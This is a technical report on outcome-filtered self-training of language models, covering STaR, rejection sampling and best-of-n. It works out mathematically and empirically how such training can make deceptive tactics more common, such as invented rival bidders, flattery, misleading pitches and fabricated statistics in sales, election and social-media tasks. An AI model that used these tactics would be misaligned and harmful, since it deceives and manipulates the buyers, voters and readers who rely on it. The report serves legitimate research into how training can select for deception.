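# Outcome-filtered self-training and the selection of manipulative tactics

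## How models are trained on their own successful interactions

Outcome-filtered self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it produced itself. Developers let the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the rest, which means training it further on this smaller, chosen set of examples. The approach suits mathematics well because a short program can check whether an answer is right. Researchers have since applied it to tasks where each attempt is a conversation, such as haggling over a price, pitching a product, arguing a case before a judge or playing a party game with secret roles.

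Success in those tasks depends on what another agent comes to believe or agrees to do. A lie that closes a sale passes the filter just as an honest pitch does, so this kind of training may systematically favour deceiving or manipulating the other agents. Whether it does depends on who or what decides success, and on some easily overlooked details of the training.

### The loop

An episode is one complete interaction between agents, from the opening message to the scored result. One round of training runs like this:

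1. Developers take a set of scenarios and have the current model play several episodes in each, with enough randomness in its choice of words that the attempts differ.
2. A scoring rule gives each episode a number. It might record whether the answer was correct, how much the deal was worth, or which side the judge picked.
3. A success filter, meaning the rule that decides from the result which episodes to keep, discards the rest.
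4. Developers fine-tune the model on the kept transcripts, which raises the probability of the words the model wrote in them.
5. The new model goes back to step 1.

Step 3 can select the best answers for each prompt or the best answers overall. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives a toy example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt gives one training example for every prompt. Keeping the best five answers overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. In a negotiation, the prompt includes the other negotiator, so the second rule would favour examples involving the people who were easiest to win over.

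Step 4 is also complicated by the words in a transcript that the model did not write. *EvolveSearch* (2025) trains a web-searching agent only on the agent's own actions, excluding text that came from outside. Applied to a conversation, the same method would train the model on its own lines and use the other party's replies as context.

The whole procedure has a compact mathematical description. Write $x$ for the scenario, $y$ for a transcript, $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the current model produces that transcript, and $v(y,x)$ for the filter, which equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) expresses the method as ordinary training on samples with $v = 1$, which pulls the model towards the distribution

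$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,v(y,x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,v(y',x)}.$$

This formula describes the model's earlier behaviour, conditional on success. Filtering only deletes failures, so any two successful transcripts keep the same odds relative to each other, however differently they succeeded. A tactic therefore becomes more common only if episodes that use it succeed more often than episodes that do not. The formula gives no probability to a tactic that the model never tried. Real training can depart from the formula, since a model fine-tuned on a finite pool of transcripts can overfit to that pool or generalise from it in unplanned ways.

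### The named methods

Training language models on their own successful interactions descends from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) devised for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A slow "expert", a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move, chose moves in a large set of positions, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learned to imitate those choices. The apprentice then steered the search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated. In one test, a search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Most language-model versions replace the tree search with drawing many attempts and keeping the good ones.

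In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out a chain of reasoning and then an answer, and they kept the reasoning whenever the answer was correct. Each round, they started again from the original model and trained it on the newest data.

This loop stalls on problems that the model never solves, because those problems contribute nothing to the training set. The remedy in STaR is "rationalisation". The researchers show the model the right answer as a hint, have it write reasoning towards that answer, and then delete the hint before training, as if the model had got there unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it reasoned from a few worked examples in its prompt, 68.8% after STaR without rationalisation and 72.5%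 with it. (Deleting the prompt that produced a behaviour is harmless enough here, but it carries its own danger when the behaviour is a bad one.)

STaR and the methods that build on it rest on the assumption that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better reasoning. This is often true, but a model can also guess correctly. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a guess is right about a fifth of the time, and the filter keeps the reasoning that came before it, however bad. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and models trained on those did worse. They identify two-way decisions as an especially bad case and leave filtering out bad reasoning there as an open problem. The same problem would also apply to sales and debate verdicts, which are very often two-way decisions.

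Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several attempts per prompt and keeps the best, or all that pass, for training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, distinguish it from STaR, which draws a single attempt per prompt and restarts from the original model each round, whereas rejection sampling usually continues from the current one. Meta used only rejection sampling for the early rounds of feedback training of its Llama 2 chat models, with a second model trained on human preferences scoring the samples (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). When each round used only samples from the round before, the model improved overall but got worse at some things, such as composing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by mixing in top samples from all earlier rounds.

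People in robotics and game-playing tend to call this method filtered behaviour cloning. "Behaviour cloning" means training a model to imitate recorded behaviour, and "filtered" means that only episodes above some score are used. It remains a standard baseline. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), for example, includes a version in which a robot-control model makes 30 attempts at a task and then trains on its own successes. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, applied the method to bargaining through self-play, in which copies of the same model take all the roles. Their model played 500 games a round for up to ten rounds. Each game yielded two transcripts, one from each player's side, and the model trained only on transcripts that scored above the round's average. The threshold therefore changes with the model's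 performance, so a style of bargaining that passed easily in round one may fail in round five. One player's transcript can also enter the training set without the other player's transcript of the same game.

For most purposes, these are the same method with different settings. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) groups STaR and several related methods together as reward-weighted fine-tuning in which failed attempts get a weight of zero.

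### When the episode contains other agents

When a program checks a model's answer against a stored solution, the model can fool it in narrow ways, such as by guessing, but cannot change the solution through persuasion. In a negotiation or a debate, another participant often decides whether the model succeeds. The model can then succeed by changing what a buyer, voter, opponent or judge believes, whether or not the new belief is true.

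Putting several agents into an episode does not create this problem by itself. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, trained a team of three models in which a generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises it and a refiner writes the final version. They sampled a branching tree of such exchanges, compared every final answer with the known solution, and passed the scores backwards, so that a draft or a critique earned the average success of everything that followed from it. Steps scoring above 0.5 counted as good. A verifier could in principle talk the refiner into a wrong answer, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the stored solution has the last word. (MALT is only partly a success filter. All three models train on the good steps, and the verifier and refiner then get a further stage that uses the bad ones.)

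Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *SiriuS*, did something similar with teams of language models playing roles such as physicist, mathematician and summariser. They kept the trajectories that scored above a threshold and repaired failed ones using feedback from an extra agent that had the true answer, a method similar to STaR's rationalisation. They filtered by outcome because, they argue, a successful joint trajectory probably contains something useful even if nobody can identify which steps mattered. With GPT-3.5, the trained team reached 74.2% accuracy on a set of biomedical questions, compared with 56.4% for a single model.

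In SiriuS, Zhao and colleagues also ran their training pipeline on three bargaining games, rewarding each agent for its own payoff instead of a correct answer. They had to change little else about the training. In one game, the seller would accept anything above 40 and the buyer anything below 60. Untrained sellers mostly settled below 50, while trained sellers consistently got 50. The paper reports win rates, payoffs and prices for these games, none of which shows whether the agents were honest. A seller may have learned to hold firm or to invent a rival bidder, and either tactic could lead to the same price.

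### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Telling those two sellers apart takes some definitions. Suppose a model is selling a used car.

Persuasion, in the ordinary and acceptable sense, gives another agent reasons or information that it can weigh for itself. For example, someone selling a car might show the buyer its service record. Manipulation influences a choice by bypassing or corrupting the other agent's judgement. The seller might learn that the buyer is afraid of breaking down at night with a small child in the car, and keep returning to that fear until the buyer stops comparing prices. This is manipulation even if everything the seller says is true. Deception is manipulation that causes another agent to believe something false, in a way that serves the deceiver. The seller might say the car has never been in an accident, knowing that it has. The seller can also deceive by saying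 something true but misleading, such as that the last owner never had a problem with the car, without mentioning that they owned it for only a week.

The definition of deception depends on what a statement does and whom it benefits, so it does not require settling whether a language model has intentions. A weak model that confuses its own instructions will make false statements that benefit nobody, so an experiment that counts every false statement as deception will overcount. Experimenters can check whether the errors tend to favour the model. A lie that nobody believes has deceived no one, but experimenters will generally want to count it because it shows what the model attempted.

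Researchers usually measure manipulation with an audit, in which a model or a person reads the episode together with the private information that the participants hid from each other. Experimenters can do this because they wrote the private information themselves. For example, if they wrote that a car had been in an accident, an auditor can easily spot a claim that it hadn't. Misleading truths are harder to spot, and manipulation without falsehood is harder still, because there is no private fact to compare with the transcript and the auditor has to judge what counts as undue pressure.

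Audits make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more than they might seem to. Let $d$ be the true share of deceptive episodes, $s$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $f$ the share of honest episodes that it flags wrongly. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\,d + f\,(1-d).$$

A fairly accurate hypothetical auditor catches 90% of deceptive episodes ($s = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones ($f = 0.05$). If 5% of episodes are deceptive, the auditor flags 9.25% of all episodes, and slightly more than half of those flags are false alarms. If training then doubles the true rate to 10%, the measured rate rises by less than half, to 13.5%. Training can also change the kind of deception. If the true rate doubles but the model moves from flat lies to misleading truths, and the auditor catches only half of them, the measured rate is 9.5%, almost the same as before training.

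Most large experiments need a language model as auditor, since people are too slow to read thousands of transcripts. The measured rates then depend on the choice of model, because two auditors with different thresholds for "misleading" can report quite different rates for the same episodes. Comparing rates before and after training, using the same auditor, is generally more reliable than relying on either rate alone. Having people label a sample by hand helps further, because it gives an estimate of $s$ and $f$.

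### Training that also uses the failures

A success filter discards failed episodes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that an error that recurs in the rejected samples therefore never receives an explicit penalty. Its probability falls only indirectly, because training raises the probability of the kept episodes and probabilities must sum to one.

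Reinforcement learning on outcomes is closely related to filtered self-training, but it lowers the probability of badly scored episodes as well as raising that of well-scored ones. In the basic version, the update for each episode is the direction that makes the episode more probable, multiplied by its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, failures contribute nothing to the update, and Zelikman and colleagues use this to present STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning. With rewards of 1 and −1, failures do contribute, and Xiong and colleagues describe the result as fine-tuning on the successes plus "unlearning" on the failures. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes a group of attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the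 success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this changes in practice. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and averaged its scores over three tests. The model scored 23.6% before this training, 52.3% after plain rejection sampling, 56.1% after a lightly modified version of rejection sampling and 56.3% after GRPO. The difference in the variety of outputs is clearer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that rewarding successes alone makes outputs less diverse, while penalising failures alone preserves diversity and works surprisingly well. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms the loss of diversity, but finds that training on either successes or failures alone damages reasoning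 and that penalties alone worked well only for certain models.

All of those comparisons come from mathematics, so they are weak evidence about what happens when the checker is a person or another model. Still, the mechanics suggest that reinforcement learning directly penalizes whatever tends to lose, whereas a filter only omits it from the training data. This would discourage clumsy lies if they tend to get caught, but it would also discourage honest pitches if they tend to lose.

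Preference optimisation, the other large family of methods, trains on labelled good and bad examples without a separate reward model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single examples marked good or bad. An experimenter can build either kind of dataset from outcomes by marking successful episodes as good and failed ones as bad. Lambert notes that DPO-type methods often lower the probabilities of both responses, with the rejected one falling further. A tactic that appears in the preferred examples can therefore become less probable in absolute terms, which cannot happen to the episodes kept by a success filter if the model fits them properly.

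These training methods overlap. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats ordinary fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning, and many real systems combine methods in sequence, including MALT and the later Llama 2 models. But the methods differ enough that a result from one may not hold for another. Much of the evidence on whether training for success leads to manipulation comes from reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, and only part of it comes from filtering for success alone. This report therefore names the method behind each result that follows.

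## How a success filter changes the share of a tactic

A success filter only deletes failed episodes, so a tactic that succeeds more often than average makes up a larger share of the episodes that remain. Suppose a model playing a seller invents a rival bidder in 20 of every 1,000 episodes. Those 20 episodes succeed 60% of the time, and the other 980 succeed 50% of the time. The filter keeps 12 episodes with an invented bidder and 490 without one, so the tactic's share rises from 2% of the original episodes to 2.4% of the training set. A model that reproduces its training set exactly will invent a bidder in 2.4% of its next episodes.

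### The odds formula

In general, let $s$ be the share of episodes that use the tactic, $a$ their success rate, and $b$ the success rate of the rest. The share among the kept episodes is

$$s' = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}.$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of episodes with the tactic divided by the number without it:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds by $a/b$, the tactic's success ratio. If the two success rates stay constant, $k$ rounds multiply the odds by $(a/b)^k$. This is what happens to a tactic that starts at 2% when other episodes succeed half the time:

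| Rounds | Share if $a = 0.6$ | Overall success rate if $a = 0.6$ | Share if $a = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 51.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 44% | 54.4% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 83% | 58.3% | 0.003% |

The filter increases the share of manipulative tactics only where they succeed more often than honest ones. If buyers usually see through the invented bidder and walk away, the same procedure nearly eliminates the tactic, even if no one labels it as dishonest. Whether this kind of training encourages manipulation therefore depends on the success ratio, which has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

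How fast a tactic's share grows depends on the ratio of its success rate to that of honesty, not the difference between them. If the tactic succeeds 95% of the time and honesty 85%, the ratio is about 1.12, and four rounds raise the tactic's share from 2% to 3%. If the rates are 15% and 5%, the difference is the same but the ratio is 3, and four rounds raise the share from 2% to 62%. A success filter therefore spreads a tactic fastest on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed.

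*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives a more general form of the same update from Bayes' rule. Russo proves that an exact version of the update can never lower the success rate, and describes it as conservative because it fails by hardly changing the model. In one example, a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of the update raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option.

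That guarantee applies to success as the filter measures it and gives little assurance about which tactics spread. In the seller example, the first round raises the overall success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point but makes invented bidders a fifth more common. After ten rounds, the tactic is more than five times as common as at the start, while the success rate has risen by about one percentage point. A developer who watched only the success rate would probably not notice that the tactic was spreading.

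Russo left open what happens over many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of decision problems the process converges to the best performance available from actions that the original model had some chance of taking. If the tactic is a single choice made at the start, the tactic with the highest success rate eventually accounts for nearly all of the model's choices, however small its advantage. This can take many rounds, since going from 2% to 90% takes 34 rounds with a success ratio of 1.2 and 308 rounds with a ratio of 1.02. Liao and colleagues ran at most ten rounds in their bargaining experiments, so a tactic with a very slight advantage would hardly have spread.

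### Keeping the better of two attempts

Many developers compare attempts with each other instead of keeping everything that succeeds. In the simplest version, the model makes two attempts at the same scenario and the developer keeps the better one. Both attempts use the tactic with probability $s^2$, in which case the kept one does too. Exactly one uses it with probability $2s(1-s)$, and in those mixed pairs the tactic wins with some probability $q$. The new share is

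$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)q = s + s(1-s)(2q-1).$$

The tactic's share, $s$, grows if the tactic wins more than half of the pairs in which only one side uses it. Even if it wins all of them, its share rises only to $2s - s^2$, because it can't win pairs in which neither side uses it. One round can therefore at most about double the share of a rare tactic, for example from 2% to 3.96%.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) give the exact formula for the best of $n$ attempts in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind method for training a model to imitate its own best attempts. One round multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$. They also point out that taking the best of $n$ from a model that already imitates its best of $n$ is equivalent to taking the best of $n^2$ from the original. The increases therefore compound over rounds, and an unbeatable tactic that starts at 2% reaches 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%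 and 48% over five rounds of best-of-two.

A filter that keeps every success can multiply a tactic's share by at most one divided by the overall success rate. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a tactic could become up to 20 times as common in a single round.

The two procedures can also change the same tactic's share by different amounts. Suppose the scores are simply pass or fail and the developer breaks ties at random. Then $q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$, so the effect of best-of-two depends on the difference between the success rates, not their ratio. With rates of 60% and 50%, one round of best-of-two raises the tactic's share from 2% to 2.2%, compared with 2.4% when the developer keeps every success. The increase is smaller because best-of-two keeps one episode from every pair, including pairs where both attempts failed.

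Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the attempts, so a lie that scores far above the others counts no more than one that scores just above them. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their method more robust to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

Researchers often measure how far training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. To calculate it, take outputs from the new model, work out how many times likelier the new model is to produce each one than the old model was, and average the logarithms of those factors. Identical models have a divergence of zero. For best-of-$n$ selection,

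$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\pi$ is the original model, $\pi^{(n)}$ is one that reproduces its best-of-$n$ outputs, and the logarithm is natural. The bound is 0.19 for $n = 2$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. It grows slowly because each doubling of $n$ adds at most about 0.7. Even choosing the best of a thousand attempts makes the new model's outputs likelier by a typical factor (a geometric mean) of no more than about 370.

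This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is its value when the new model always gives the better output, but the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. The expression is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the same one almost never appears twice among the $n$ samples, which is usually true of long conversations.

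We can infer little about any particular tactic from the bound, because it averages over everything the model writes. On its own, a rise in a tactic's share from 2% to 3.96% is a divergence of only about 0.008, a small part of the 0.19 that best-of-two allows. A dishonest tactic could therefore become twice as common while the model as a whole stayed very close to the original.

A filter that keeps every success implicitly limits how far the model can change, and Russo shows that this limit is stricter than a KL limit for very rare behaviour. Russo measures change by the chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalises moving probability towards actions that the old model seldom took. With a fixed budget of chi-squared divergence, an action that started with probability $\delta$ can reach a probability of at most the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$, while a fixed KL budget allows the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$.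 For a tactic that appears once in 10,000 episodes, these are 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constants. Reinforcement learning with a KL limit can therefore raise the probability of a very rare trick faster than a single round of filtering can.

### Thresholds and lucky starts

Unlike best-of-two, a single score threshold for all scenarios keeps more episodes from the easier ones, such as those where the buyer has a large budget. Any tactic that is more common in those scenarios therefore looks more successful than it is. Suppose half of the scenarios are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. The model flatters the buyer in 6% of easy episodes and 2% of hard ones, and flattery has no effect on the success rate in either. Flattery then appears in 4% of all episodes but 5.2% of the kept ones. If the developer instead keeps one episode per scenario, its share stays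 at 4%.

A model that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of scenario would learn to flatter as often as before in each. In practice, a model could easily learn the cruder lesson that good sellers flatter.

Comparing attempts at the same prompt doesn't remove luck within each conversation. The same buyer might give in during one attempt and walk away in the next for reasons unrelated to what the seller said. Russo notes that filtering on success selects for this luck as well as for good actions, and a model that imitates the actions cannot recreate the luck.

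High thresholds also favor risky options. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options. One has an average reward of 0.9 and almost always yields close to that, while the other 99 average 0.5 and tend to yield either very little or a lot. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the good option clears it reliably and the others mostly don't. Beyond a certain point, only the volatile options ever clear it, and training lowers the average reward.

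Bluffing in a negotiation could easily be a volatile option of this kind. For example, an honest seller might reliably make $50 profit, while a bluffing seller makes $90 three times in ten and otherwise loses the sale, for an average of $27. A threshold of $60 keeps only bluffs, while a threshold of $40 keeps every honest deal and 30% of the bluffs. So bluffing gains share only if it passes the filter more often than honest selling does, and the filter's criterion may be quite different from what the developer, or even the seller, would want.

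### The link to policy gradients

A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters to raise its expected reward fastest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the success probability, $J(\theta) = P(v = 1)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

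Fine-tuning on successes raises the average log-probability of the kept episodes. If the model has just generated those episodes itself, the direction of the first step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid v=1\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[v(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}{P(v=1)} = \frac{\nabla J(\theta)}{P(v=1)}.$$

The two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, which the developer can account for by adjusting the step size. Russo observes that a developer who collected fresh episodes after every step would be running REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm.

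Developers usually take many steps on the same batch, and the equality then breaks down. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what remains of it. Write $\pi_0$ for the model that generated the episodes. The success probability of the model in training is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,v(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[v(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)\right],$$

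because $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$. The right-hand side is, apart from constants, the fine-tuning objective. Training on successes thus raises a lower bound on the success probability. The bound is exact at the start and becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that generated the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving more weight to the kept examples that an updated model finds likelier. Their version scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

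This link with reinforcement learning also depends on the model learning from its own episodes. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on someone else's demonstrations is equivalent to a policy gradient in which each example gets an extra weight of one over the probability the model assigns it. A dishonest line that the model would almost never have written could then get a very large weight.

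Penalising failures with a score of −1 instead of 0 doubles the length of the expected first step but doesn't change its direction. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes, subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect on the expected gradient when the episodes are fresh, because raising the probability of some outputs always lowers that of others by the same total. With a finite batch, the failures do add information about what to avoid.

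Training only on successes and pushing a model away from old failures differ more in the later steps. A model trained only on successes can do no better than match the kept episodes, so the process is stable, but the model stays close to the one that generated the data until developers sample again. Pushing a model away from failures has no such stopping point, because the objective keeps improving as the probability of a failed transcript approaches zero, which can eventually wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* handles this by reducing the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

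The number of gradient steps per round also affects how fast rare tactics spread. Biologists describe how traits spread through a population with the replicator equation, a continuous version of the odds formula. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes it as a rule that the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the strategy's success minus the average success, so the rate doesn't depend directly on how common the strategy is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that plain gradient ascent on a mixture of policies follows a similar equation, but with an added factor for each policy's current share. With two policies, that factor makes the log-odds of a tactic grow about 13 times more slowly at a 2% share than at 50%. A developer who takes only a few small steps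 per round will therefore spread a rare lie more slowly than the odds formula predicts.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A filter can select only tactics that appear in the episodes a developer samples. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost any tactic could in principle appear, but a tactic that the model uses on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of not appearing in a round of 500.

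Developers often add hints or instructions to make success more common, as in STaR's rationalisation. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, show that hints change the effective rewards in training unless someone corrects for them. In their example, two correct answers have probabilities of 1% and 4% without the hint, and 10% and 2% with it. Their effective rewards become 10 and 0.5, even though the checker scored both answers 1.

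The same calculation applies to a seller instructed to close the deal at any cost. Suppose the instruction raises the share of episodes with invented bidders from 2% to 20%, and the developer deletes the instruction from the transcripts before training. If episodes with invented bidders succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, invented bidders appear in 23% of the kept episodes after one round, a larger share than after ten rounds without the instruction.

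The formula also treats a tactic as if it were the only thing that varied between episodes. Fine-tuning copies whole transcripts, so a useless tactic can spread by appearing alongside a useful one, an effect population geneticists call hitchhiking. Suppose a good opening offer raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, and flattery does nothing. The model flatters in 10% of episodes, and it makes a good offer in half of those but only a fifth of the others. Episodes with flattery succeed 55% of the time and the rest 46%, a success ratio of about 1.2. Repeated filtering raises flattery from 10% to about 22%, where it stops because every episode then has a good offer and flattery no longer predicts success.

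Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found a similar problem in mathematics. Solutions with correct final answers often contained wrong or irrelevant steps, and training on more of them could amplify spurious correlations until extra data stopped helping or did harm. Their remedy was to find the first step in a failed solution from which the model's continuations tended to end in wrong answers, and train the model to avoid that step. This improved results as much as having eight times as much synthetic data. Doing the same for a negotiation would mean replaying it many times from each message, with the other party present, to find out which messages mattered.

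If the buyer never learns, $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the tactic keeps spreading. But the buyer may be learning too, and buyers who train against sellers who invent rival bidders will probably come to believe such claims less. Suppose the tactic's success rate starts near 60% and falls by four points for every ten-point rise in its share. It reaches the honest rate of 50% when a quarter of episodes use the tactic, so the share settles there instead of continuing to grow. However, suspicious buyers might also stop believing sellers who really do have another offer. That would lower $b$ as well, and the lie could keep its advantage.

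How quickly buyers learn depends on what happens to the losing side's transcripts. In self-play, a filter that keeps only the winner's transcript trains the model on the lines that fooled the buyer and discards the buyer's mistaken replies. This avoids teaching the model to be gullible, but training never directly penalises believing the lie. The model can still learn scepticism from episodes in which a suspicious buyer won. *RM-R1* (2025), on training models to judge answers, argues more generally that keeping only high-reward examples leaves fewer of the cases that would expose a bad habit, so a finite training set can miss patterns that are rare but consistently harmful.

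Finally, fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour in situations that the training data never covered. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation. Selecting or generating the data can introduce a hidden trait, such as a particular persona, along with the intended skill, and a model that sees the two together cannot learn one without the other. The trait then appears in response to unrelated prompts. A success filter could introduce a willingness to mislead in this way, so that a model trained to sell cars became less honest about medicine. In the paper's account, however, every training example carries the trait, whereas only 2.4% of the seller's examples do after the first round. The effect should be weaker at that stage, and would presumably grow as the tactic spread.

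## When an audience chooses the winning message

Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts succeed when an audience prefers them to the alternatives. The audience often cannot check what it reads, so an invented detail can help a message as much as a true one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model trains on the messages that audiences choose. Their main method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with two attempts per prompt, so the best-of-two arithmetic applies directly.

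### Training on the messages that won

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. For sales, the model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. For elections, it read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a short speech. For social media, it read a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 different ones for testing.

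For each training item, the model wrote two candidate messages, each preceded by private reasoning. Twenty simulated audience members then read both messages and voted. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character biographies (one sample character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). The researchers kept only the message with the most votes and its reasoning. They fine-tuned the model for one epoch, a single pass through the kept messages, and did not repeat the process.

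A majority vote can turn a weak preference into strong selection. If each of 20 voters independently preferred a misleading pitch 60% of the time, that pitch would win about 81% of its contests. Twenty characters played by the same model probably agree with each other more than independent voters would, which weakens the effect.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. Because the model learns from the losing message too, this version isn't a pure success filter.

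After training, GPT-4o audited the test messages against their sources, using one question for each kind of bad behaviour:

- Misrepresentation in sales pitches means conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law.
- Disinformation, in speeches and posts, means any number or statistic that does not appear in the source.
- Populism means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
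- Unsafe encouragement means glamorising dangerous or illegal acts in a post.

Only misrepresentation and disinformation have much to do with deception. A populist speech may be manipulative without making anyone believe something false.

### What changed after training

The table gives the percentage of test messages that GPT-4o flagged. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home instead of by a biography. The last two columns compare the relative effect of plain filtering with the two audiences.

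| Measure | Model | Untrained | Filtered | Text feedback | Change from filtering | Same, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +57.1% | +8.5% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +5.7% | +10.7% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +22.3% | −12.0% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26.2% | +2.0% |
| Election populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +12.5% | +24.5% |
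| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +6.2% | +14.3% |
| Unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +5.6% | −13.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +26.5% | −7.7% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +139.2% | −11.9% |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −14.7% | −25.1% |

With the first audience, filtering raised nine of the ten rates. The exception was Llama's disinformation rate on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64%. With the second audience, filtering raised five rates and lowered five.

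Most of the absolute changes are small. The 57% rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation amounts to about five more flagged pitches among 1,024.

Training also made the models more successful, though unevenly. El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test items and measured how far its win rate exceeded 50%. With filtered training, Llama exceeded 50% by 6.26 percentage points in sales, 4.16 in elections and 2.82 on social media. Qwen exceeded it by 0.08 points in sales, 2.41 in elections and 5.44 on social media.

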